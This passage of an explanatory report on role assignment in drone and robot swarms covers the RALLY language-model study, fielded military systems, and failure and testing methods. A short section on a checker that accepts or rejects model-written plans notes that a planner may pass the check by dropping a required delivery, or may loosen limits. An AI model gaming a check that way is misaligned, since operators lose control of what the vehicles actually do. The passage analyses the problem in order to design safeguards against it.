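3. Neighbouring drones exchange their positions, roles and intended targets.
4. The language model receives this information and recommends a final target.
5. Separate navigation software flies the drone there.

#### How the network learns to assign roles

The network estimates a value Q_i(o_i, k) for each role k, which is the expected total future reward if drone i observes o_i and takes that role. The drone takes the role with the highest value.

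The difficulty in training is that the reward goes to the whole group. If the eight drones do well, it isn't clear whether drone 6 helped by being a coordinator. The researchers therefore added a second network, RMIX, which combines the eight separate values into one estimate for the group, Q_tot. RMIX can't give any drone's value a negative weight, so raising one drone's value never lowers the group's estimate. Each drone can then choose the best role for itself, and the combination will also be the best one by RMIX's estimate. Training adjusts the networks to reduce

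(R + γ · Q′_tot − Q_tot)²

where R is the reward just received, Q′_tot is the best estimate for the situation that follows, and γ, set at 0.95, makes later rewards count for less. In other words, the estimate before each decision should match what actually happened plus what the group can still expect.

Eight drones with three possible roles each have 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations, too many to explore efficiently at random. Training therefore started from recorded role choices made by OpenAI's GPT-4o. After training, the drones no longer need RMIX, because each can choose a role from its own observations.

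In the example Wang and colleagues analyse, the language model suggested that drone 6 become a commander and head for the upper-left corner of the map. The network made it a coordinator instead. After receiving information from the neighbours, the model recommended the same corner, so the drone's destination did not change.

#### What the simulations found

The researchers compared RALLY with three other methods over 30 test runs. CIHRL uses trained networks without roles, CoNavGPT uses a language model as a central planner without training, and DITTO has language models choose their own roles. RALLY had the highest average reward and the least variation. CoNavGPT and DITTO also beat CIHRL, though DITTO did so only slightly and its results were erratic. When the swarm grew from 8 drones to 9, 10 and 11, CIHRL's results fell sharply, while RALLY's held up.

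The average reward was highest with three roles. With executors alone, it was about −3,000, the lowest of the four set-ups. Rewards were mostly negative because collisions and encounters with the pursuer carried heavy penalties. Adding commanders raised the average slightly but made the results much less consistent. Adding coordinators as well improved both the average and the consistency. Adding a fourth role, a decoy to distract the pursuer, made both worse.

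The paper also includes a proof that asking the model twice is better than asking it once. The proof assumes that the extra reasoning leads to better choices, which is most of what needs to be proved, so the real evidence is the simulations. It is somewhat unclear how hard the simulated task was, because the pursuer moves at twice the drones' speed in the text but at three-quarters of their speed in the table of settings.

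All the tests were simulated. The main ones used simple points moving on a flat map. In a second simulator, real autopilot software flew eight virtual quadcopters at a fixed height, and the paper describes four moments from one run. At one of these, the swarm split into groups of three and five, each with its own commander, and drone 7 moved between the pursuer and the others.

Slow answers are a serious obstacle to using this on real aircraft. The researchers shrank the language model so that it might fit on a drone, but even on a powerful desktop graphics card the small versions averaged 14 to 18 seconds per answer. At one metre a second, a RALLY drone would travel about 14 metres while waiting for the fastest version, on a map whose target points lie within a 16-metre square. An aircraft flying at 15 metres a second would travel more than 200 metres in that time. Wang and colleagues plan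 to work on faster answers.

### Letting a model propose and a checker refuse

Wang and colleagues also had to handle unusable answers from GPT-4o, which occasionally named "region 8" when the software needed the coordinates of a permitted point. They wrote a fallback for each role. A commander keeps its first choice, a coordinator adopts a valid commander's choice or keeps its own, and an executor follows any commander or coordinator available.

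They were stricter when they collected GPT-4o's answers to train the smaller model. An answer had to pass four tests:

- the target was on the permitted list;
- the text contained no stray symbols;
- its length was between 200 and 400 tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes;
- the resulting reward was at least −3,000.

The researchers set out to collect 12,000 answers and kept 8,231, so nearly a third failed. Some may have failed only because of their length, so this figure is not a rate of dangerous errors. The first three tests check the answer's form. Only the fourth measures whether the decision worked, using a reward that the simulator can calculate only after the drones have acted.

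Well-formed answers can also be unreliable. When Weiner and Korpan reworded a task, the robot rankings changed. In another experiment, a lead robot sent faulty code to its whole group. Neither experiment shows how often a model would misread an operator's order to a mixed group.

A common safeguard is to let the language model propose a plan and have a conventional program accept or reject it. The program applies fixed rules that engineers can read and test. For the rescue mission, it could check that each vehicle has the equipment for its job, that no route enters a closed zone, and that C has a countersignature before it leaves. It could also check that the batteries will last. If the plan requires A to search a strip for 12 minutes, relay messages for 20 and fly home for 5, A needs 37 minutes of power. If A has only 35, the program rejects the plan, however convincing the model's explanation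 is. This safeguard works only if the model cannot send instructions to the vehicles any other way.

The checker would not have caught the mistake about the village, because the plan obeyed every limit on the map. The problem is worse if the model leaves out "stay clear of the village" altogether, because then there is no closed zone to check. Operators can avoid this by drawing important limits on the map themselves and sending them directly to the checker, so that the model cannot remove or loosen them. The checker also depends on the map being up to date. If the map shows a bridge that has since collapsed, the checker will approve a route across it.

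The designer also needs rules against omissions. A plan that sends no vehicle to strip 6 breaks no rule about zones or batteries, so a separate rule has to require either a vehicle for every strip or an explanation on the operator's screen. Such rules matter most when the model may revise a rejected plan. If a plan is rejected because C cannot reach the patrol before sunset, the easiest way to pass the check is to remove the delivery.

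The operator needs to see a plain-language summary of the accepted tasks before the group leaves. Conventional software should generate this summary from the task list, because one written by the language model may repeat the operator's order correctly while the task list contains something else.

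## What have armies and companies shown so far?

Unlike researchers, who usually publish enough about their methods for others to check them, armies and companies mostly release videos, interviews and short announcements that rarely explain how the software makes decisions. Their systems are easier to compare by asking who sets the roles, whether any machine leads, what happens when a machine is lost, what a person must approve, and who verified the claim.

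Six systems from four countries fairly represent the public evidence. The two Ukrainian systems are Swarmer's software and Sine Engineering's Pasika. Auterion, an American company, sells Nemyx. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested a team of four ground vehicles at Fort Knox, Kentucky, in October 2026. China's Atlas launches drones from trucks, and students at the Moscow Aviation Institute are designing a system for search missions. In the table, "not disclosed" marks information missing from the press, company and government accounts.

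| System | Who sets the roles? | Does a machine lead? | What happens after a loss? | What must a person approve? | Who verified it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swarmer | Not disclosed; the reported group had one scout and two bombers | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | The operator finds the target; any later approval is not disclosed | Press reports of one mission; larger tests are the company's claim |
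| Pasika | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | The operator identifies targets and gives the order to strike | One soldier who uses it |
| Nemyx | Software matches drones to targets in order of priority | Not disclosed | Another drone takes over the lost one's target | The operator selects the target | Company claim; a Pentagon video shows several strikes |
| Fort Knox team | The operator gives the team its mission; the division of jobs is not disclosed | One vehicle drove in front; whether it coordinated the others is not disclosed | Not disclosed | Any firing | The Army and DARPA, with invited visitors watching |
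| Atlas | Software, according to state media | A command vehicle controls the drones; a leader among them is not disclosed | The manufacturer says its swarms recover, without details for Atlas | Not disclosed | State media only |
| Moscow project | The drones divide tasks among themselves | Yes, several drones coordinate | The group is meant to reorganise | Not disclosed; no constant human control | Nobody yet |

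Of the six, only the student project clearly gives some of its machines a coordinating role, and it is also the only one that had not yet been tried on real vehicles.

### Small groups in Ukraine

In February 2025 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister and now its defence minister, announced that a dozen Ukrainian companies were working on drone swarms. He wanted the first swarms in service by the end of that year. According to The Straits Times, the company Swarmer reportedly had its first success in September 2025, with one operator controlling a scout and two bombers. The operator used the scout to find a target, and the bombers then attacked it automatically.

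If the bombers in a group like this cannot scout and the scout cannot bomb, their equipment determines their roles, and the allocation software can choose only between the two bombers. The mission therefore shows that one person could run three aircraft with different jobs, but it provides little evidence about whether the software can change those jobs. If the scout crashed, a bomber with a good enough camera might be able to replace it, but Swarmer's reported success is no evidence that the software would reassign the bomber.

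It is also unclear what "automatically" means here. Marking the target may have been enough to send the bombers, or the operator may have had to confirm it first, which would have allowed another chance to correct a mistake.

Swarmer says it has since tested groups of up to 25 drones. That would be a large increase from three, but the number of drones doesn't show how much coordination the software handled. The software needs most of the functions of task allocation if the drones share out a changing list of jobs, but little beyond collision prevention if each drone follows a separate route. Swarmer's claim would be more informative if it included how often the drones changed jobs and whether they did so without the operator.

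Sine Engineering's Pasika, whose name means "apiary", handles a drone's communications and navigation and plans its flight path. The drones fly themselves to an area chosen beforehand and circle there, in radio contact with each other, until they receive an order to strike targets that the operator has identified. The public description doesn't mention roles or a leader, and drones that wait for instructions in this way may not need either.

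An operator in the 11th Brigade of Ukraine's National Guard, who goes by the call sign Samosud, told the newspaper that Pasika had been highly effective against massed assaults that might have moved too fast for individual drones. His account deserves more weight than a company's because he has seen the product work in combat and presumably has nothing to sell. But he is only one person, and he was judging the whole product. Better navigation or a sturdier radio link could explain the improvement even if the coordination between drones contributed nothing. The Ukrainian defence ministry's claim about doubled cargo deliveries has the same problem.

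Another Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, is aiming for what it calls "massively scalable autonomy", in which vast numbers of drones would fly and find targets on their own. It lists navigation without GPS, take-off and landing, and the detection and identification of targets among the challenges it still has to overcome. Those are mostly abilities of a single aircraft, and a drone that cannot navigate reliably is poorly suited to taking on an extra role in a group.

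#### Large numbers are weak evidence

On 13 March 2026, Russian military commentators described "massive" Ukrainian strikes by 300 to 400 drones on a narrow front. The Straits Times suggests that swarms may have played a role, but 300 drones flown by 300 separate pilots could look much the same from the ground.

In Gaza in 2021, Israel used what the newspaper calls the first combat drone swarm. Five years later, it is still unclear how the drones communicated with one another, so outsiders cannot tell whether they had a leader, assigned roles by auction or took instructions from a computer on the ground.

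### Nemyx and the lost drone

Auterion makes the most specific public claim about lost drones. Its chief executive, Lorenz Meier, says that its Nemyx software lets drones communicate so that they attack targets in order of priority, and that if one drone is lost, another automatically takes over its target. The software runs on Skynode, a small computer that Auterion sells for drones. In January 2026 the US Department of War released a video from its Swarm Forge programme in which several drones using Nemyx hit targets in quick succession. After the operator selects a target, the software carries out the rest of the attack.

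Several allocation methods could produce the behaviour Meier describes, including a central planner, an auction and a fixed queue like the one Russia's V2U drones reportedly use. All three would look the same to an outside observer as long as the radio worked.

The differences would appear when a drone lost contact but kept flying towards its target. Meier's public description doesn't include the timeout after which another drone takes over, or the rule for a drone that regains contact. A video of a run in which every drone arrives wouldn't show them either.

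The Straits Times reports that this capability may already be in use in Ukraine. Auterion has supplied the country with tens of thousands of Skynode kits, but that figure does not show how many groups are using them to reassign jobs. The kits also provide navigation and can keep a drone locked on to a target, which are both useful to a pilot flying a single aircraft.

### Four vehicles at Fort Knox

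DARPA's trial is better documented. On 15 October 2026, four driverless ground vehicles searched for simulated enemy forces on the St. Vith range at Fort Knox. OKDIARIO's *Cuatro vehículos autónomos de DARPA buscan objetivos solos en Fort Knox* relays in detail an article about the trial that the US Army published a week later. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* quotes DARPA's blog post, in which the four vehicles "worked as a team".

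1. The trial began with a simulated warning based on satellite images. The operator used it to give the team a mission.
2. To set a route, the operator only had to mark a grid over ground that the vehicles could cross. They used their own sensors to drive it.
3. One vehicle went ahead while the other three waited. Partway up a hill it detected a possible target, stopped and waited for orders.
4. Two of the others moved up, and a simulated rocket hit a target about 275 metres away. The operator had to approve the shot.

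Jason Gregory, a technical adviser at DARPA, said the vehicles moved, detected targets and tracked them autonomously, but could not fire until a person told them to. The operator received each detection as a cropped image from the vehicle.

OKDIARIO calls the vehicle in front the *vehículo de cabeza*, or lead vehicle. It led as the first car in a convoy does, by finding the way and meeting the target first. Neither OKDIARIO nor Tom's Hardware reports that it planned anything for the other three. E, by contrast, could lead the rescue group from anywhere within radio range.

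The third and fourth steps do not show why two vehicles moved up while another stayed back. That reason would matter most for judging the allocation. Software on the vehicles may have chosen these roles from their positions and equipment, the operator may have ordered them, or the organisers may have fixed them in advance. If the organisers fixed them, the vehicles would still have driven themselves, but nothing would have assigned roles during the trial.

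The driving will probably be the strongest part, because the vehicles come from Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency (RACER), a programme whose minimum goal is to drive off-road as fast as a human would. RACER concentrates on driving algorithms that can run on different hardware. Gregory said the software took about five years to develop and can now go into any vehicle with the right sensors and electronic controls. DARPA's *RACER’s finish line* (2026), published nine months before the trial, described a programme nearing its end after years of testing with the Army and the Marine Corps. An Army engineer brigade had already used one of RACER's heavy vehicles in a combat-breaching demonstration at Fort Hood, Texas, in October 2025.

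According to the Army, the Fort Knox test was the first of the whole chain, from a satellite image to vehicles on the ground. Before that, the team had tested components and their integration at the companies' own sites.

#### What the approval covered

As stated, the approval rule is the clearest in the table. According to a DARPA statement quoted by Tom's Hardware, the operator approves "any type of engagement", and Gregory's remarks agree with this. The rule covers firing. The vehicles did not need approval for each movement or detection, and it is not known whether they would have needed it to swap jobs.

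Requiring an operator to approve detections guards against acting on a wrong detection, but it doesn't help when the software misses something. If the same software searched for the lost patrol and mistook the tarpaulin they were sheltering under for a rock, the operator would receive no cropped image to approve or reject.

Press summaries can make it unclear which tasks the robots do themselves. Campbell and Slayton (2026), in *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets*, introduced the vehicles as robots that can hunt targets and "coordinate attacks". The hunting broadly fits Gregory's account. "Coordinate attacks" could suggest that the robots organised an attack among themselves, but in Gregory's account the operator decides whether to attack, and the account does not explain who organised the movements before that decision.

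#### How strong is the evidence?

About two dozen military and government visitors watched the trial, so there is little doubt that it took place, but they did not evaluate the system independently. OKDIARIO notes that nobody has published figures for hits, misses or response times. A single public demonstration is weak evidence of reliability, because a system that fails one time in five would still get through it 80% of the time.

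The trial also had no reported losses. Three of the vehicles carried a drone in a closed box, so the group was mixed at least in its equipment, and a mixed group would be a good test of reassignment. If the front vehicle had broken down on the hill, one of those behind might have taken its place, or the operator might have had to replan the mission. It is unclear from the published accounts which would have happened, or whether any of the drones took off.

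OKDIARIO reports that US European Command asked for the trial, while Tom's Hardware reports that European allies did. DARPA planned another trial for December 2026 to collect soldiers' opinions. Those opinions could show whether the controls make sense to users, but soldiers can comment on how the software recovers from a loss only if the organisers arrange one.

### The rest of the American effort

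The US Army is combining many kinds of unmanned equipment in its exercises. Military Times' *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (2026) describes Project Sandhills 2.0 at Fort Bragg, where autonomous trucks, drone swarms, mine detectors, obstacle-clearing robots and anti-drone defences worked on the same problem. Soldiers planned the flight routes for at least some of the drones. Here too, a person had to authorise the weapon on an anti-drone turret.

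Military Times does not mention software that assigned jobs to these machines. The Army's officers could have assigned every machine in the ordinary way, so using the machines on one problem does not show that software divided the work among them.

The Army Research Laboratory has more to show in the way of method. In a study dated 30 September 2026, 13 soldiers spent two weeks operating a simulated formation against an opposing force that other people controlled. The formation had:

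- a crewed control vehicle;
- two robotic combat vehicles;
- an aircraft from the Army's programme to replace its helicopters;
- shared "launched effects", which are small drones released from other vehicles or aircraft.

The formation adapted quickly and developed effective ways to coordinate. The soldiers' ratings of their workload stayed stable as the missions became more complex. This trial was more demanding than a fixed course because a human opponent can look for weaknesses and change approach.

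Yet the study is hard to apply to the claims about Swarmer or Atlas, because it used 13 people and those systems reportedly need one. With that many people, good coordination may depend heavily on soldiers talking to each other. Military Times also notes that the laboratory tested one formation in a simulation under defined conditions, which is very different from an operational brigade manoeuvring by itself.

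The US military is pursuing procurement without waiting for stronger results. In July 2026 the Army chose four companies to build prototypes of autonomous vehicles that can clear obstacles and minefields, with an assessment planned for early 2027. On 1 October the acting Army secretary, Adam Telle, ordered the creation of a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command. Its priorities for purchase and delivery by fiscal year 2028 include resupply by watercraft, reconnaissance, and teams of crewed and uncrewed vehicles. The Pentagon's contest for an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator might produce software to coordinate these vehicles.

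### One vehicle for 96 drones

China's state broadcaster, CCTV, showed the Atlas drone swarm system on 25 March 2026. SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft* describes a launch truck called Swarm-2 that carries 48 fixed-wing drones, a command vehicle that can reportedly manage up to 96 drones, or two full truckloads, and a support vehicle for supplies and maintenance. CCTV compared the system to one person flying 100 kites on a single string.

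The footage showed three similar-looking targets. Atlas allegedly coordinated the reconnaissance, identified which one was a command vehicle and sent drones after it. SlashGear does not report how many drones took part. The figure of 96 drones is a claimed capacity, and a demonstration with three targets would need far fewer.

Atlas's command vehicle appears to be a ground control station from which a person directs the drones. The manufacturer built it for that role, so it is not a lead machine in the sense that E was. Nothing in the description indicates that the software promotes a drone to lead the rest. The drones are supposed to make some decisions themselves, sharing information and adjusting their positions in tight formations to allow for wind, but flocking rules can do that without assigning roles.

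It is unclear from Chinese accounts of Atlas what its 96 aircraft would do without their single control point. They might finish their last tasks, return home or carry on under a leader from within the group. SlashGear warns that everything known about the system comes from state media and state-affiliated experts, and it found no independent verification of any of the capabilities.

#### The manufacturer's own reservations

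The launch truck bears the logo of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a large state-owned defence company. In September 2026 one of its research institutes published an assessment of Chinese drone swarms, which the state newspaper Global Times summarised in *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026). The institute wrote that China had "fully mastered" task allocation that adapts during flight, along with formation changes and route planning, for large groups of fixed-wing drones. It also claimed that swarms of identical drones could recover by themselves from combat losses, broken communications and electromagnetic interference.

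These claims come without test figures. The limits the institute admits are more informative, and the most important concerns mixed groups. It considers swarms of identical machines mature, but says that keeping mixed groups resilient under jamming is still a challenge. Gaps also remain in coordinating machines across air, land and sea. It expects mixed swarms to become practical gradually, after breakthroughs in algorithms, coordination and long-range networking.

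Recovering from a loss is easier when the machines are identical. If one of 48 identical drones crashes, any of the other 47 can do its job, and the software mainly has to pick the nearest one with enough battery. In the rescue group, A could replace B in the same way, but no other vehicle could replace C. Roles matter most in groups like that. By the institute's own account, Chinese swarms are strongest in groups of identical machines, where roles are simplest to assign.

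CETC's institute also cautions that flying hundreds of drones together is not the same as being effective in combat. It criticizes duplicated projects and a focus on hype over tangible results, and it calls for common standards, more frequent demonstrations and realistic drills. These criticisms deserve more trust than its praise, because a manufacturer has little reason to invent faults in its own field. Still, the institute has some interest in making them, because a list of unsolved problems is also an argument for more research money.

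Chinese state media have also shown "robot wolves", four-legged machines that come in fixed reconnaissance, combat and supply types. Because a machine's type fixes its job, many of the roles are assigned at the factory. Software can still choose which supply wolf makes a delivery, but it cannot turn a reconnaissance wolf into a carrier if the last supply wolf breaks down.

Civilians have also used drone swarms. According to CCTV, meteorologists used them in July to observe the whole landfall of Typhoon Noul, the first time China had followed a typhoon this way. Liang's account leaves out how the drones shared the work. Scientists tend to publish their methods, so flights like these could eventually reveal more about Chinese coordination software than a military broadcast does.

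### A coordinating role on paper

The Moscow Aviation Institute's project comes closest to the group that went looking for the patrol. CNews' *В МАИ разрабатывают интеллектуальную систему управления роем дронов для сложных миссий* reports that students there are designing a swarm for missions such as finding people lost in mountains or forests. It has three roles:

- scouts gather data with thermal imagers, ordinary cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light;
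- relays keep the group's internal network running;
- "intelligent centres" analyse the data as it arrives, coordinate the others and make decisions.

The drones are supposed to divide the tasks among themselves, cover for one another and rearrange the group when links or aircraft are lost. They would navigate without GPS and process their data on board, sending only finished results to the ground station. This would save much radio capacity but leave the operator with less evidence to check, because a message that strip 4 is empty is harder to question than the pictures it is based on.

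One of the students, Alexei Koshelev, describes the control as decentralised, with the right to decide spread over many independent centres. The group would therefore have several lead machines at once, and losing any one of them would not stop the mission. But it would need a rule for conflicting orders, and CNews does not report one or say how a drone becomes a centre. The job requires a larger computer, so the choice may be settled before take-off by which drones carry one, as it was for E.

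In February 2026 the students were still building the simulator in which they planned to test how the drones communicate, and trials on real aircraft were to follow. Koshelev said that each of the techniques already existed but that nobody had yet presented a system combining them all. His claim was about the design's ambition, and the students had not yet tested the group's planned behaviour after a loss.

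### Has anyone fielded an automatic choice of leader?

None of the public accounts of these six systems describes software that automatically chooses a lead machine. They mention no election, order of succession or rule for handling a leader that reconnects after a break in communications. Nemyx comes closest because it replaces lost drones, but this changes a drone's job and does not appoint a new leader.

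Other companies market software for controlling groups of robots, including Shield AI (Hivemind), Swarm Aero (Legion) and Ukraine's Ark Robotics (Frontier). A buyer could ask each of them the same five questions, and would be wise to treat the answers as company claims until someone else has tested them.

Armies and companies may have the feature without disclosing it. Armies have good reason to keep the rules for choosing a leader secret, since an enemy could use them to find the leader. Some products may also leave the feature out on purpose. Perdix flew without a leader, and a group that waits for an operator's instructions, as Pasika's does, may not need one.

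For now, the best public evidence that real machines can replace a lost leader comes from the laboratory tests by Zhu and colleagues.

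## What makes the assignments fail, and can testing find out?

A lead robot that switches off causes a fairly simple failure, because it stops giving orders. Other faults leave every robot running but assign a job to the wrong one. Messages can go missing, robots can act on different information about the situation, and a position estimate or suitability score can be wrong. All the robots can share a software fault, or one of them can send false messages.

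Most of these faults begin as a small error in one place. They spread because allocation software uses data from each vehicle to decide what the others do.

### Lost messages and conflicting pictures

In the earlier three-vehicle example, the best plan made A the relay, B the scout and C the carrier. Suppose interference blocks B's heartbeats for a few seconds, and A's software removes B from its roster. The best plan for A and C alone is for A to scout and C to carry, so A switches from relaying to scouting. B still has the three-vehicle table and keeps scouting. The group now has two scouts and no relay, so more messages go missing.

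In *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication*, Lott and Honary (2026) measured how often lost messages prevent agreement. They gave four simulated robots ten places to visit and let them exchange messages for up to 500 rounds. A plan counted as stable if every place was on exactly one robot's route and the plan had stopped changing. They tested each method 100 times.

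| Method | How the robots plan | Stable plans, no messages lost | Stable plans, half of messages lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPC | Each robot plans for itself and some team-mates, then they settle conflicts | 100 | 100 |
| DMCHBA | Each robot runs the Hungarian method on its own copy of the distances | 100 | 100 |
| ACBBA | Consensus-based bundles without synchronised exchanges | 98 | 9 |
| DGA | Each robot keeps improving plans for the whole team and shares them | 100 | 4 |
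| PI | Robots take on or drop places according to how much each adds to a route | 70 | 3 |

DMCHBA sent no messages in this test, so its perfect score is not evidence that it copes with lost ones. All four robots got the same answer because they started with the same coordinates and did the same calculation. Vehicles on a real mission would rarely have identical data.

Poor communication did less harm once the robots started moving, because a moving robot needs only its next destination and can correct the rest of its route later. DGA almost never reached a stable plan when half the messages were lost, yet across all the degraded conditions its busiest robot travelled the shortest distance on average. At 40 per cent message loss, that robot travelled 24.4 steps, 11 per cent more than with perfect links.

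Lost reports caused wasted trips, because a robot that doesn't receive the report that another has visited a place will go there itself. Across the degraded conditions, DGA and HIPC averaged about 1.4 duplicate visits per mission, and DMCHBA averaged about 1.7.

Unlike a real radio, the simulation always delivered the robots' warnings about their next move, so lost messages could not cause collisions. Jamming would disrupt those warnings too, and it can cut many links at once, just when the group most needs to agree on a new plan.

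### Wrong positions and wrong scores

Robots can avoid the problem of lost messages by assigning tasks without communicating. In *Communication-Free Distributed Multi-Robot Task Allocation under Partial Observations Using Labeled Multi-Bernoulli Filtering* (2026), each robot estimates where the others are and uses those estimates to work out which robot should take which task, so errors in the estimates can lead to poor assignments.

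Suppose two aircraft, A and B, have two strips to search, and both are closer to strip 1. A is 300 metres from it and B is 400 metres from it, but A underestimates B's distance by 150 metres. A therefore calculates that B is closer, leaves strip 1 to B and heads for strip 2. B's estimates are correct, so it leaves strip 1 to A and also heads for strip 2, which leaves strip 1 empty. The robots in this design repeat the calculation as they move, so one should eventually turn back, but it will have wasted part of its battery by then.

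False satellite signals can shift several vehicles' estimated positions by the same amount, which is harder to detect. If every estimate is 300 metres too far east, the calculated distances between the vehicles are still correct, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error. The group divides up the strips without conflict but searches the wrong ground. To detect the error, vehicles need a second source of position, such as camera images matched to a map.

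A wrong score can also put the wrong robot in command. In the earlier example using Bhatt and colleagues' formula, with most of the weight on energy, B beat D by 0.79 to 0.56 because D had only 30 per cent of its battery left. If D's battery gauge sticks at 90 per cent, D's score becomes 0.92 and D wins. Their design makes a leader step down when its score falls below a threshold, but the stuck gauge keeps D's score high. D may go on leading until its battery is empty, and the group will then need another election.

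### Why spare machines do not cure a shared fault

Spare machines protect a group from faults that strike machines separately. Suppose five vehicles each have a 10 per cent chance of failing during a mission, the failures are independent, and the group needs at least three vehicles. The chances that exactly five, four or three survive add up to

0.590 + 0.328 + 0.073 = 0.991

so the group has enough vehicles left about 99 times in 100. Now suppose that the 10 per cent is the chance of a fault in software that all five run. Either all five survive or none does, and the group's chance falls to 0.9, the same as for a single vehicle.

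Even an unlikely shared fault can add more risk than separate failures do. If each vehicle still has a 10 per cent chance of failing on its own, and a shared fault has a 1 per cent chance of stopping them all, the group's risk of failure rises from about 0.9 to 1.9 per cent. Adding two vehicles cuts the risk from separate failures to about 0.02 per cent, but the total stays just above 1 per cent. Adding more vehicles with the same software cannot bring it below 1 per cent.

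In May 2025 the US Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats when the boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*. The boats relied on the same autonomy software, Anduril's Lattice. Crews were towing them to shore until nine the next morning, though the Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Either a programming fault or a bad instruction sent to every boat could have stopped them. In both cases, a spare boat with the same software would probably have stopped too.

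Besides software, vehicles may share a map, satellite signals or a radio frequency, or receive the same faulty update. Shared faults can also arise inside one aircraft. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* gives each drone two navigation channels, each expected to fail about once in 10,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both channels fail in the same hour about once in 100 million hours, a tenth of the design's limit of once in 10 million. If 1 per cent of failures affect both channels, the rate rises to once in a million hours, ten times the limit.

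Running different software on different vehicles would reduce this risk, but developers would have to write and maintain each version. Some risk would remain, because two teams working from the same faulty specification can make the same mistake.

### How many liars can a group tolerate?

Many allocation methods assume that every robot is honest. *Hierarchically Decentralized Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Task Allocation System* (2024) explicitly assumes that the robots in its auctions bid honestly, although their sensors are noisy. In such an auction, a robot that submitted the highest bid for every job would win them all, even if it could do none of them.

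That would be a Byzantine fault, whether an enemy had taken control of the machine or a damaged memory chip was corrupting its bids. A group of n machines can reliably agree despite f machines with such faults only if n is at least 3f + 1.

1. A faulty machine may also stay silent. If the others insist on more than n − f reports, they may wait for ever, so they must be able to decide with n − f.
2. The f missing reports may belong to honest machines with slow links. In that case, all f liars are among the machines that did report.
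3. That leaves n − 2f honest reports against f false ones. The honest reports are in the majority only if n − 2f is greater than f, which means that n must be greater than 3f.

If one machine in a group of three sends false reports, the others can count on receiving only two reports, one of which may be false, and they cannot tell which. In a group of four, they can count on three reports, and the two true ones outvote the false one. A group therefore needs more machines to tolerate one that sends false reports than to tolerate one that crashes.

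| Machines in the group | Crashes it can survive with majority voting | Liars it can tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | 3 | 2 |

Digital signatures prevent E from forging a report from A. If every message arrived within a known time, signatures would also allow smaller groups to agree. But radio links can delay a message indefinitely, so the 3f + 1 rule still applies.

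A simple majority is also no longer enough to elect a leader. Suppose D and E both stand for leader in a group of five. B votes for D, A votes for E, and C, which is faulty, votes for both. Each candidate has three votes, counting its own, so the group has two leaders in the same term. Qin and colleagues use a larger quorum, (N + f + 1)/2 rounded up, where N is the size of the group and f is the number of faulty machines. For five machines with one faulty, that makes four votes. Any two sets of four out of five share at least three machines, and at least two of those work correctly and will not vote twice, so two candidates cannot both win. But with the larger quorum, the group can lose only one machine, instead of two, and still make decisions.

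Qin and colleagues tested a shared log of role changes by running each member as a separate program on one computer, with one program sending contradictory records. The other programs all detected the contradiction and kept identical logs. The researchers have not tried this on physical robots or across several computers.

The vehicles can all agree on a false report. If E tells every other vehicle that it has searched strip 5 when it has not, the others have no contradiction to detect. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that a valid signature on a sensor reading proves only which sensor sent it. Trust scores like those of Bhatt and colleagues can lower a misbehaving machine's standing, but only after another machine has detected the misbehavior. The group may have to send a second vehicle to check an important strip.

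### What each kind of test can establish

Engineers can run a simulated mission thousands of times and change one thing at a time, but a simulation can reveal only the problems that its model includes. *LAEI*, published in 2026, tested its mothership in a simulation of five drones flying on a flat map with eight fixed obstacles. The researchers removed one drone, and the mothership adjusted the goals of the remaining four. Coverage rose from 83.12 to 85.76 per cent.

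That gain of 2.6 percentage points is relative to the same four drones with unadjusted goals. Without a figure for all five drones, it is unclear how much of the lost coverage the mothership recovered. Coverage is the share of sample points within sensor range of a goal, so it measures how well the software placed the goals, not what the drones observed.

The researchers also compared LAEI with five other control methods. LAEI finished in 84 steps with no collisions. The next fastest, a similar learned controller without a mothership, took 100 steps but covered slightly more ground. The slowest took 140, and one method had four collisions. These results support the claim that supervision speeds up a mission. They are weak evidence about how LAEI handles damage, because the simulation did not fully model failures, poor links or noisy sensors. If the mothership is lost, the drones are meant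 to continue with their last instructions, but the paper gives no measurements of that case.

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a model of the software has a certain property in every case the model covers. It can prove, for example, that two leaders never win the same term, which no number of trials can establish. But the proof applies only when its assumptions are true. A proof for Raft assumes that machines do not send false messages, and C's double vote violates that assumption.

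The program on the vehicle may also differ from the model. Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026), in *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, ran a mathematically based collision check on eight small quadcopters flying outdoors. They allowed the program 5 milliseconds to forecast a drone's movement, but it took up to 16. The program refined its forecast in rounds and started another round whenever any time was left, even if there was too little to finish it. The researchers then made the program estimate how long each round would take before starting it, which cut the longest forecast time to 5.3 milliseconds.

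In fault injection, testers cause a fault on purpose and observe the response. For example, they might drop half the messages, remove a drone or add a program that sends false information. This is the most direct way to find out whether a group can replace a lost relay or reject a returning leader. It covers only the faults that testers think of, and faults that are harmless alone can be dangerous together. A group might recover from a lost leader and from a weak link, but fail when it loses the leader while the link is weak.

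Field trials can expose problems that nobody thought to model. Phillips and colleagues used a simulator with perfect radio links, but outdoors each drone received only about 60 per cent of the messages it should have. Two of the eight drones also had much more variable delays than the rest, despite identical hardware and software. Such trials are rare. The researchers surveyed 330 recent papers on controlling, verifying or assigning tasks to swarms, and found that only 8 per cent included an outdoor experiment and 1 per cent involved more than three aircraft.

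Trials also bring together machines that engineers have tested separately. In July 2025 a drone boat stalled during a US Navy test off California. While officials were trying to fix a software glitch, another drone boat ran into it, Reuters reported the following month. Rival companies had built the boats, so testing either company's boat alone could not have produced the collision.

Each method misses different problems, so engineers often combine them. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a general review of assurance for autonomous systems, describes a project on robots that grasp space debris. The project used proofs, simulation, fault injection, monitoring during operation and physical tests. Carrying the results over from simulation to hardware was still an open problem.

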